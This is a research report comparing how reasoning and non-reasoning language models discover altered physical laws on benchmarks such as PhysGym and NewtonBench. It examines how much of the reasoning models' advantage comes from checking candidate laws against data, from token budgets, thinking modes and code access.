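Picking the best of several candidate laws is part of checking, and some models do it much better than others. Huang and colleagues measured the gaps mentioned earlier between the best candidate and the submitted law. They reran the code that the models had written for 66 of the problems, recovered the candidates and scored them on held-out data.

These gaps account for much of the difference between the weaker and stronger models. On the same 66 problems, the fit scores of submitted laws averaged 0.37 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.53 for GPT-6. Adding the gaps, 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6, puts the average scores of their best candidates at roughly 0.51 and 0.56. By this estimate, about two thirds of GPT-6's lead came from choosing better among its candidates and a third from proposing better laws.

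The estimate is rough because the gaps exclude problems for which Huang and colleagues could not recover any candidates. It also counts lucky fits in a model's favor, since a model that tries many formulas will usually have one that happens to do well on the held-out data. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that checking affects scores.

Stronger models also sometimes choose the wrong equation. GPT-5.5 had to find the hidden law behind simulated measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the right type of law, and a quadratic for comparison, then submitted the quadratic. Both can fit data that curve gently upward, but the quadratic scored only 0.25 out of 1 for recovering the equation.

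In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini produce 20 laws for each of the 118 problems and then choose the best from groups of five. They gave it the problem and the full training data but no feedback from the scoring. In 60% of the groups, another candidate was at least as good as the chosen law on both fit and validity and better on at least one.

We can't tell from the 60% alone whether GPT-5.4-mini chose better than chance. If fit and validity were unrelated and no laws tied, another law would beat a random pick from five on both scores about 54% of the time. If the two scores always ranked the laws in the same order, this would happen 80% of the time.

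In the same experiment, GPT-5.4-mini mostly failed to pick the better laws when it had more candidates to choose from. Going from five candidates to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 percentage points and the best available validity by 5.3, but the laws the model chose improved by less than two points on either measure.

GPT-5.4-mini is a reasoning model and ran with medium reasoning in these tests. Its results show that reasoning training does not guarantee good checking, even when the model only has to compare a set of finished laws with the data. The other two models with published gaps, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, are also reasoning models, so the gaps cannot show whether reasoning training helps.

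### The value of a poor fit

A poor fit is more informative than a good one about whether a model checked its law against the data. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of properly checked laws fit the data well, and that 60% of unchecked laws do too, because the model has learned the relevant physics or the data are easy to match. A good fit then multiplies the odds that the model checked by only about 1.6. A poor fit divides those odds by eight, because 5% of checked laws fit poorly, compared with 40% of unchecked ones.

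When measurements are noisy, even the true law won't fit them exactly, so a fit counts as poor only if it is worse than the noise can explain. PhysGym's measurements have no noise, so if a model proposes a law that fits the earlier results badly, it either failed to check the law properly or didn't check it at all.

PhysGym scores the best of a model's several tries on a problem, so a low score means that none of the laws the model put forward for testing came close to its own data. Taking the best try also makes high scores less trustworthy. Claude's poor fit at level 1 is therefore stronger evidence that it checked badly than the reasoning models' good fit is evidence that they checked well.

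## What does a thinking mode change?

PhysGym's reasoning models had space to work through arithmetic and a larger token budget than Claude, and their training may also have given them a habit of checking. Any of these could help a model test a law against data, and separating their effects would take different experiments.

### How training could produce checking

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models to reason. Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no reasoning training, and used reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems to produce an experimental model, R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Software rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

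The training then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Suppose the model recomputed its result in six attempts and got three of them right, but got only one of the other ten right. The six attempts with recomputing have an average advantage of 0.58, and the other ten average −0.35. Training therefore makes recomputing more common, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

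The same rule rewards useless checks. If the model writes that it is checking its result in a correct attempt but only copies the result again, that text also gets the full 1.73.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the number of reflective words in its reasoning, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. Some of the increase in reflective words may come from longer responses. "Wait" became much more common after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length.

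Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that a model already shows occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen had often checked its work and backtracked before training, and Llama had not.

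Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama worked examples that contained these habits before the reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. When the examples were the same length but filled with placeholder text, it stayed at 30–35%. This is good evidence that the habits raised the scores, rather than the longer text.

Countdown is closer to testing a law than most maths problems are, because each candidate solution has to match a number. In one typical check, Qwen wrote that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. But a law has to match many measurements rather than one exact target.

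Training a model to answer correctly does not always make it better at judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve maths problems or to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The table shows how often the models correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

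| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that when models learn to solve problems, their ability to judge solutions does not improve to match. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model improved at judging almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that as models learned to give correct answers, they got better at judging their own final answers, but their judgement of the full reasoning could get worse.

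Longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of better checking either. The largest model solved about 38% of the maths problems after learning to judge and 39% after learning to solve, but it wrote only about a quarter as many tokens after learning to judge.

The kind of check also matters. *S²R* (2025) reports that models that have to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare the results. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) notes that most self-verification in reasoning models checks whether the steps are logically valid. Neither check would catch a law derived correctly from the wrong physics. If a model derives an inverse-square law in a world where force falls with distance to the power 1.5, repeating the derivation gives the same wrong law. To find the error, the model has to calculate a force from the law and compare it with a measured one.

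### Room to work

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can draw on all the text before it. A model that writes a predicted force of 5.3 can compare it with the measured value on the next line. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation internally.

Writing out a check uses up tokens, as some made-up but plausible figures show. Suppose it takes 80 tokens to put one set of inputs into a law, calculate the prediction and compare it with the measurement. The total cost is:

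tokens = number of laws × number of observations × tokens per comparison

Checking one law against 20 observations takes 1,600 tokens. At this rate, Claude could check three laws within its 5,000-token limit in PhysGym, while the reasoning models could check 31 within their 50,000-token limit.

A model can save tokens by dropping a law as soon as it clearly fails. If three wrong laws each fail within three observations, rejecting them takes 720 tokens, and a full check of the fourth law brings the total to 2,320. A limit of 5,000 tokens therefore makes thorough checking harder but still possible. A model with a code interpreter can run all the comparisons with one short program.

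A model with a larger token budget can also find better laws without doing more checking, because it can spend the extra tokens on deriving a law or planning experiments.

### Three different comparisons

To compare reasoning with non-reasoning, researchers may use two differently trained models, one model with thinking on and off, or one model at different levels of effort.

PhysGym compares differently trained models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are more closely matched because both were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but their later training differs in more than reasoning. R1 was trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning, more training on both reasoning and ordinary answers, and a final stage that also rewarded helpfulness.

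*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by training copies of one model on 80,000 answers either with or without reasoning. The copy trained with reasoning did far better on maths. But its examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and the other copy's came from a different collection, so the examples may also have differed in quality.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how one model can answer with or without thinking. Researchers at Alibaba first trained their largest Qwen3 models to reason, then trained them further on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. Each answer without reasoning began with an empty thinking block, which is a marker that opens the reasoning followed immediately by the marker that closes it. To turn thinking off, software puts this empty block at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to its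 answer. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes.

The largest Qwen3 model scored 81.5% on a 2025 maths competition with thinking on and 24.7% with it off. On a general knowledge test, it scored 92.7% with thinking on and 89.2% with it off. Thinking evidently helps more with long calculations than with recall, so it could plausibly help with checking a law against data.

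The two modes may differ in other settings too. For Qwen3, the researchers used a presence penalty with thinking off, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Checking a law against 20 observations means writing the same symbols and numbers repeatedly, so the penalty could interfere. In the prompt for one coding test, they also told the model to return only the program when thinking was off, but removed that restriction when it was on.

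Some reasoning models have no switch for turning thinking off. Researchers can instead insert an empty thinking block or a ready-made thought, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025, *The Zero-Step Thinking*). This can put a model in a situation that did not occur in its training. Even in models with an official switch, an empty thought does not always have the same effect as turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) reports that several such models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on questions about images and video when researchers left thinking on but supplied an empty thought.

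Some models let users choose how much they reason, with effort levels such as low and high. For others, researchers cap the number of reasoning tokens. When Qwen3 reaches its cap, software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence about the user's limited time. The model then answers from what it has worked out so far. A cap might therefore interrupt a model halfway through checking the second law it has proposed.

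The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that, without a token cap, sometimes reasoned indefinitely and never gave an answer. The evaluators capped every thinking model at 32,000 tokens to prevent this.

The choice of token cap can reverse the measured effect of thinking. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "some boys play" believes that not all boys do. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's rate of "yes" answers by 37 points with a cap of 128 tokens, but lowered it by 22 points with a cap of 1,024.

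A model can also score higher with more effort because it finishes more tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) is a benchmark in which teams of models have to take the right actions on a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Between thinking off and capped thinking, timeouts fell from 75 to 41, while wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Among episodes that did not time out, the success rate rose from 31% to 38%, which could be luck. Much of the gain from capped thinking therefore came from teams acting in time. With no cap, the success rate was higher than the capped version could have reached by avoiding timeouts alone.

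### "Off" may not mean off

Switching thinking off removes the separate space for reasoning, but a model can still reason in its visible answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three types of question. They used another language model to judge whether the text around each answer contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation or comparison. Its judgements agreed with human labels 98.8% of the time. The table shows how many answers contained such a step.

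| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with an instruction to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

Proposing a law is an open-ended task, so a model with thinking off will probably show some reasoning if the reply format allows it. A single step was enough to count as reasoning here, so the 99.69% does not mean the models reasoned at length.

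On open-ended questions, the instruction to answer without reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average. For four of the models, Lei and colleagues also began the reply with "The answer is", so that the models had to answer at once. Their average accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 51 points, from 84% to 33%. Much of that accuracy evidently depended on the visible reasoning. PhysGym's reply format may have had a similar effect on Claude.

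Another of their experiments is close to checking a hypothesis. They asked Qwen3-32B either to answer maths questions or to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. With thinking off, the model showed explicit inference in 90% of its replies when finding an answer, but in only 37% when judging one. A model with thinking off might likewise approve a proposed law without writing out any comparison with the data, though it could still do some of that comparison internally.

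The amount of reasoning that remains with thinking off varies a lot. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 500 maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,384 tokens per problem with thinking on and 958 with it off. Occurrences of words that signal visible reflection, such as "wait" and "hmm", fell from 83,703 to 646.

In Tan and colleagues' tests on problems from a maths competition, skipping the thinking block lengthened the average reply of one large reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from 11,155 tokens to 13,933. Skipping the block shortened the average reply of a smaller model from the same family from 15,024 tokens to 1,352. A study that reports only the setting could therefore use "no thinking" to describe very different amounts of reasoning.

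Companies' thinking settings are not equivalent either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared a lower and a higher setting in five models and recorded how many reasoning tokens they used at the higher one.

| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Average reasoning tokens at the higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking requested | Thinking, up to 1,024 tokens | 33 |
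| GPT-5.5 | No effort | Medium effort | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal thinking | Low thinking | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | On | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | On | 2,639 |

Gemini's minimal setting still allows a little reasoning, so for that model Madur compared less thinking with more. Claude averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning with its thinking mode on, less than half the 80 that one comparison takes in the made-up example above. These were moral questions, and Claude would probably write more about a table of measurements. Still, a study of checking needs to report how much each model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its visible answer.

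### Which comparison could reveal checking?

Only a comparison of differently trained models can show what reasoning training does, because the other two comparisons use an already trained model. If two models share a base and get the same prompt, token limit and opportunity to work through the problem, extra training is the likely reason the reasoning-trained one proposes laws that fit better. That training could have improved its algebra or its knowledge of physics as well as its checking.

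Turning a model's thinking mode on or off doesn't change its stored knowledge, so a difference in performance between the two modes can't come from having learned more physics. A small difference is hard to interpret because, with thinking off, the model may have checked its hypotheses in the visible answer. A large difference shows that thinking helps, but the model may have used it to derive better laws rather than to test them.

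Changing the reasoning effort allows a more specific test. Checking a law against more observations takes more tokens, while deriving one from a description of the system does not. If checking improves the laws, a model given 20 observations should therefore need a larger token budget to get the full benefit than a model given five. This would not be conclusive, because looking for patterns in the data also takes longer with more observations.

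Kou and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and made it answer from what it had written so far. Researchers could help test whether checking a law against data improves it by making these cuts just before and just after the model compares its law with the measurements. Suppose the comparison reveals a mismatch and the model submits a better law after the second cut than after the first. If cuts the same distance apart elsewhere in the reasoning make less difference, the comparison probably caused the improvement.

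## Does the advantage remain when the models are more alike?

In PhysGym, the non-reasoning model came from a different company than either reasoning model and had a tenth of their token limit. NewtonBench includes a much closer pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained only R1 to reason at length before answering. Zheng and colleagues found that R1 recovered the correct form of the law in 43.4% of attempts and V3 in 8.9%.

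### The tasks

Each of NewtonBench's 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the simulator returns the law's own output, such as a force. In a "simple system", it returns a quantity that depends on that output. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, the model chooses a gas and the distance to a wall, and receives the time an echo takes to come back. It has to work out the speed from this time before it can look for the law. A "complex system" usually puts more equations between the law and the measurement. The prompt describes these other equations, so only the altered law is unknown.

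The laws also have three levels of difficulty. An easy law has one or two changes from the textbook version, and the medium and hard versions each add one or two more. In one series, the gravitational force is proportional to m₁m₂/r^1.5 at the easy level, (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 at the medium level and (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 at the hard level.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether models could guess these laws without data. They gave three models only a description of each task and a hint that the law differed from the real one, and none got any law right. On an older set of tasks that other researchers made by rearranging known equations, GPT-4.1 found 35% of the answers without seeing any data. A high score on NewtonBench therefore requires learning from measurements, although knowledge of physics may help a model think of plausible alterations.

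### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Each model attempted every task four times. The table shows symbolic accuracy, in percent, when the models had no code interpreter.

| Setting | V3, easy | V3, medium | V3, hard | R1, easy | R1, medium | R1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law's output returned directly | 39.6 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 88.2 | 72.9 | 36.8 |
| Simple system | 18.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 41.7 | 12.5 |
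| Complex system | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 |

R1 did better than V3 in all nine conditions. Its score on easy laws in complex systems was about the same as V3's on easy laws with direct measurements. Each model's overall accuracy varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs, so the 34.5-point gap between them cannot be due to chance.

R1's laws also predicted held-out data better, with an average RMSLE of 1.38 against 3.02 for V3. For large values, these errors correspond to predictions that are off by a factor of about 4 for R1 and about 20 for V3.

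A model can have a low average error without finding the correct form of a law. On altered laws of radioactive decay, V3 found no correct forms, while R1 found 83% to 92% of the easy ones. Yet V3's average error on those easy laws was only 0.0 to 0.3. Most of the test times are short, so probably few atoms have decayed and many different formulas predict nearly the same number.

V3 and R1 are the same size, and in NewtonBench they had the same prompt, temperature and limits on experiments. But their later training differs in more than reasoning. DeepSeek also updated both models during 2025, and Zheng and colleagues give only the models' names, so the releases they tested may have been some months apart.

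R1 and V3 had similar amounts of data. R1 tested an average of 20.3 combinations of inputs per task, and V3 tested 18.2. But R1 wrote about 16,500 tokens per task, or 5,108 per round, while V3 wrote about 1,600 per task, or 392 per round. If one comparison between a prediction and a measurement takes 80 tokens, as in the earlier made-up example, 392 tokens would fit fewer than five comparisons, even if V3 wrote nothing else.

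V3 could have written more before submitting its law, because NewtonBench's general instructions don't stop a model from working through calculations before it requests an experiment, and V3 used an average of only 4.6 of its ten rounds. This makes NewtonBench better evidence than PhysGym that reasoning training changes what a model does when it has the chance to check. The evidence would be stronger if Zheng and colleagues had also asked V3 to show its working at length.

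### GPT-4.1 and o4-mini

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o4-mini in April 2025. They are a looser match than the DeepSeek pair because OpenAI has not said whether they share a base model. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 5.8% and o4-mini's was 47.8%, an even larger difference than between the DeepSeek models.

| Model | Symbolic accuracy | RMSLE | Tokens per task | Rounds | Input combinations tested |
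|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 3.02 | 1,587 | 4.6 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 1.38 | 16,461 | 3.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 3.82 | 2,820 | 7.6 | 80.6 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 1.24 | 11,571 | 3.4 | 18.0 |

GPT-4.1 collected more than four times as much data as o4-mini but found an eighth as many laws. It seems to have done little with the data. If writing out one combination of inputs takes about 20 tokens, the requests for experiments alone would account for more than half of everything GPT-4.1 wrote.

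### How much of the gap is calculation?

A model can set up the right test of a law and still get the arithmetic wrong. Zheng and colleagues retested the models with access to a Python interpreter, which removes most of that difficulty. If poor arithmetic were the only reason the non-reasoning models did worse, they should have caught up.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Change in points | Input combinations, without and with code |
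|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 | 37.4, 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 | 80.6, 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 | 18.2, 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 | 9.3, 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 | 8.2, 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 | 20.3, 12.5 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 | 18.0, 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 | 23.4, 14.4 |
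| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 | 21.1, 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 | 15.3, 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 | 29.3, 24.5 |

The three non-reasoning models all improved, but they remained well below every reasoning model. The gap between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini shrank from 42 points to about 26, and the gap between V3 and R1 from 34.5 to about 24.

These smaller gaps overstate how much calculation matters, because they shrank partly as a result of the reasoning models getting worse. Comparing a non-reasoning model that has code with a reasoning model that doesn't is more informative. In that comparison, code closed 13 points of the 42-point gap for GPT-4.1 (about a third) and 4 points of the 34.5-point gap for V3 (about an eighth).

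Code closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when the simulator returned the law's output directly, but about 11% in complex systems.

In heat transfer, o4-mini's advantage disappeared in one version of the task and was large in another, even when both models had code. In the direct version, where the simulator returned the heat itself, code raised GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the altered heat laws from 8% to 94%, slightly above o4-mini's accuracy with code. In the simple system, where the model has to work out the heat from three measurements of power, GPT-4.1 with code got only 8% of its attempts right and o4-mini got 67%. Arithmetic was evidently GPT-4.1's whole problem in the direct version, but the simple system also required it to decide what to calculate.

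The software that Mandve and Fernando gave to non-reasoning models helped even more with the calculations, because it also fitted a power law to the results and gave the model the estimated exponents. On 12 medium-difficulty tasks with direct measurements, the software raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy without an interpreter from 8.3% to 37.5%, although the model received only 8.8 measurements per task instead of 44. GPT-4.1 reached 43.1% with both the software and an interpreter.

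In NewtonBench's own results, o4-mini scored 78.5% and R1 72.9% on medium-difficulty laws with direct measurements and no help. The comparison is rough because Mandve and Fernando used one altered law from each area of physics and Zheng and colleagues used three. It still suggests that a large part of the gap remains after software takes over the calculations and much of the choice of experiments. The help also worked unevenly, since GPT-4.1-mini improved on only five of the 12 tasks and never solved the other seven in any version of the experiment.

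### Why code hurt the stronger models

All six models that scored above 40% without code did worse with it. The drop is clear for R1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other three it is only about twice the standard error across runs.

Zheng and colleagues think that code leads strong models to stop exploring too early. A model that can fit a formula with a few lines of Python may refine the first decent formula it finds instead of looking for a different kind of law. As evidence, they report that when they varied how many times a model could use Python, most of the change in accuracy came with the first use. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its Python calls to fit functions, while GPT-4.1 used 26% for fitting and 46% for plain arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning also came to include proportionally fewer words that they associate with exploration, such as "alternatively" and "what if".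 Qwen3-235B's wording stayed about the same, and its accuracy did not fall.

The evidence from wording is weak, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. It also gives some reason to doubt that more checking leads to better laws. Their list of words for the opposite of exploration includes "verify", "test" and "compare", and by this measure Gemini used proportionally more words for checking and analysis when it had code, but found fewer laws.

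R1's results fit the proposed explanation better. With code, its accuracy fell by six points, but its average prediction error also fell slightly, from 1.38 to 1.34, as expected if R1 more often settled for a formula that fit well but had the wrong form.

Code also left fewer rounds for experiments. In the standard setup, as Mandve and Fernando describe it, a model has ten rounds for all actions, and each Python call uses one. With code, every model tried fewer combinations of inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.5 rounds with code, so it must often have come close to the limit. In the failed run on the heat law described earlier, it wrote that it had used all its turns and then fell back on the textbook formula. R1 averaged only 5.8 rounds, so the limit cannot explain most of its decline.

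GPT-4.1, the non-reasoning model, used 16% of its Python calls to validate hypotheses, while GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model, used only 2%. Judged only by explicit tests in code, the non-reasoning model checked more. But GPT-5-mini may have done more of its checking in text, and fitting a function also involves comparing it with the data.

### Size, age and length of reasoning

Size does not explain the reasoning models' lead. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has about a twentieth as many parameters as the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 but found three times as many laws without code. Among the non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

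Age is also a poor explanation for the advantage, since the models in each pair are about equally old. Newer models don't always score higher on NewtonBench either. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a basic agent with several recent models. It scored 46.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but 37.7% with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

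The length of the reasoning is much harder to rule out as an explanation. In NewtonBench, every reasoning model wrote at least three times as many tokens as any non-reasoning model when neither could use code. The strong reasoning models also wrote more on harder tasks. GPT-5 wrote about 7,400 tokens on the easiest tasks and 36,000 on the hardest, while V3 stayed at around 1,500. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ability to put more effort into harder tasks probably explains the strong models' advantage.

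Among the eight reasoning models, those that wrote more tokens did not reliably find more correct laws. GPT-5-mini wrote the fewest, about 9,400 per task, but did better than R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B, which wrote between 13,900 and 16,500. So how a model uses its tokens matters a good deal. The useful work could be checking hypotheses, but it could equally be deriving relationships from the data or thinking of better candidate laws.

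### Better experiments or better use of data?

A reasoning model might find more laws because it runs more informative experiments. NewtonBench can't show whether this is the reason, because each model sees only data from its own experiments. The number of experiments clearly doesn't explain the advantage, since QwQ-32B beat V3 with half as many.

Ji and colleagues tested whether failures in Unsatz, where software fits the constants in a model's equations, came from poor data or wrong equations. They took 210 failed attempts at systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved and fitted GPT-6 Astra's equations to the data the unsuccessful model had collected. The equations passed the hidden tests in 193 cases. When they instead fitted the unsuccessful models' equations to GPT-6 Astra's data, only 11 of 197 passed. The weaker models had usually collected good enough data but proposed the wrong equations.

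Choosing experiments seems to matter more in *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which gave models either four observations that the researchers had chosen or the freedom to run their own experiments. On relationships from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact law 20.8% of the time with the fixed observations, but only 6.9% of the time when it chose its own experiments. On altered versions of those relationships, GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could choose. Each percentage comes from 72 attempts, so Astra's gain is only five extra successes and could easily be luck. Terra's drop from 15 successes to five is less likely to be.

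GPT-6 Astra and Terra are both reasoning models, and Ji and colleagues tested models only at their highest reasoning effort. Their results therefore show what can separate one reasoning model from another, but the same factors may not explain the gap between V3 and R1. Zheng and colleagues did not test V3 and R1 on identical measurements, where any remaining gap would have to come from how the models used the data.

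### More checking with the same model

Another approach is to keep the model the same and make it check more. Yu and colleagues did this in one part of their study with their system EpiCompass, which records a model's hypotheses and the experiments that support or contradict each one. When the model first submits a law, the system shows it the whole record and lets it confirm the law, change it or run more experiments.

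In a test using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, parts of the system were removed one after another. Removing the final check lowered accuracy on NewtonBench from 57.7% to 54.6%, a small effect that is perhaps not far above the noise. With all three parts removed, the system scored 47.8%, while the plain agent scored 46.6%. These two versions scored identically on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that they are the same agent and that the 1.2-point difference on NewtonBench is due to chance.

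Yu and colleagues also tested Popper, a method that runs experiments designed to refute the model's current law before the model submits it. The table compares Popper with the plain agent on NewtonBench and on a set of tasks about enzyme reaction speeds.

| Model | NewtonBench, plain agent | NewtonBench, Popper | Enzyme reactions, plain agent | Enzyme reactions, Popper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
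| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 67.9% |

Extra tests raised two of the models' scores on NewtonBench by about seven points and had no effect on the third's. On enzyme reactions they helped one model and badly hurt another. These effects are much smaller than the 34.5-point gap between V3 and R1, so a few extra tests before submission probably would not bring V3 up to R1's level. But the models in this study may already have done a lot of checking without being told to, so a model that rarely checks could gain more.

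Extensive checking is not enough to find the right form either, because the right formula must first be proposed. Zheng and colleagues tested PySR, a program that produces many formulas by small random changes, compares them with the data and keeps the best. They ran it only on tasks with direct measurements. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of the reasoning models, but it found fewer correct laws than any of them. On laws for the speed of sound, it had an error of 0.00025 and found the correct form 36% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini with a Python interpreter had a larger error, 0.046, but found the correct form 75% of the time.

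### One model with thinking on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off would remove most of the remaining differences between V3 and R1. The main results of NewtonBench, Unsatz, SciGame and EpiCompass don't include this comparison, or a comparison of one model at several levels of effort. Ji and colleagues ran all nine of their models at the highest setting, and Zhao and colleagues ran their five GPT models at high effort.

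The closest test varied the maximum number of turns, not how much the model thought on each turn. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated room with altered physics and did not tell them what to look for. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs with a limit of 100 turns and in 14.3% with a limit of 500. It used about 40 turns either way, which shows that raising the limit does not help if the model stops early.

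The highest effort setting can cause a model to reach its context or output limit before it finishes. In Unsatz, this ended 40 of Qwen 3.8 Max's 80 attempts and none of GPT-6 Astra's.

Non-reasoning models have also nearly disappeared from new tests. Unsatz includes none, and SciLaws-Bench includes one. The evidence for a large gap in law discovery therefore comes mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. A company training a non-reasoning model today might teach it to show more of its working in ordinary answers, and that model might do much better than V3 or GPT-4.1.

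The size of the reasoning advantage on realistic, noisy data is also unknown. NewtonBench's main results use perfectly accurate measurements. When Zheng and colleagues added even very slight noise to GPT-5-mini's measurements, its accuracy fell by 12% to 16%, while its prediction error remained fairly stable. They did not test a non-reasoning model in the same way.

The missing comparison, of one model with reasoning on and off, would not be expensive. Zheng and colleagues spent about $10,000 on all their tests. They ran Qwen3-235B only as a reasoning model, but it also has a mode without thinking. It could attempt the same 324 tasks in both modes, with the same measurements and room to show its working in each.

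## Can checking be seen in the reasoning text?

NewtonBench's scores show that reasoning models find more laws, but not how much of that advantage comes from checking. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while thinking, might provide more direct evidence. Reasoning models write far more apparent checks than other models. When researchers interrupt or alter those checks, some affect the answer, but many do not. Most of this work uses maths problems, and little of it involves experimental data.

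| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better results, as in PhysGym | That something improved the model's laws | Better physics or algebra could have the same effect |
| Number of checks in the traces | How often a model writes something that looks like a check | The check may have no effect on the answer |
| Traces with and without a check on the same question | Whether answers that include a check are more often correct | Something else may cause both the check and the correct answer |
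| Answers before and after researchers remove or alter a check | Whether the written check affects the answer | The model may check again elsewhere, or the change may confuse it |

### How often models write checks

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected 15,282 responses from eight thinking models and seven comparison models. They used GPT-4o to label which of nine behaviours each response contained. Three behaviours were much more common in the thinking models.

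| Behaviour | Thinking models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction (revises an earlier step or claim) | 21–55% | 3–15% |
| Hypothesis testing (considers alternatives, cases or interpretations) | 22–52% | 4–18% |
| Uncertainty (expresses doubt or confusion) | 25–85% | 4–28% |

"Hypothesis testing" has a broader meaning here than in this report, and includes responses that list two possible readings of a question without testing either. The questions covered maths, logic, general knowledge and images, so the models had no experiments to run. Self-correction is closer to the last step of checking.

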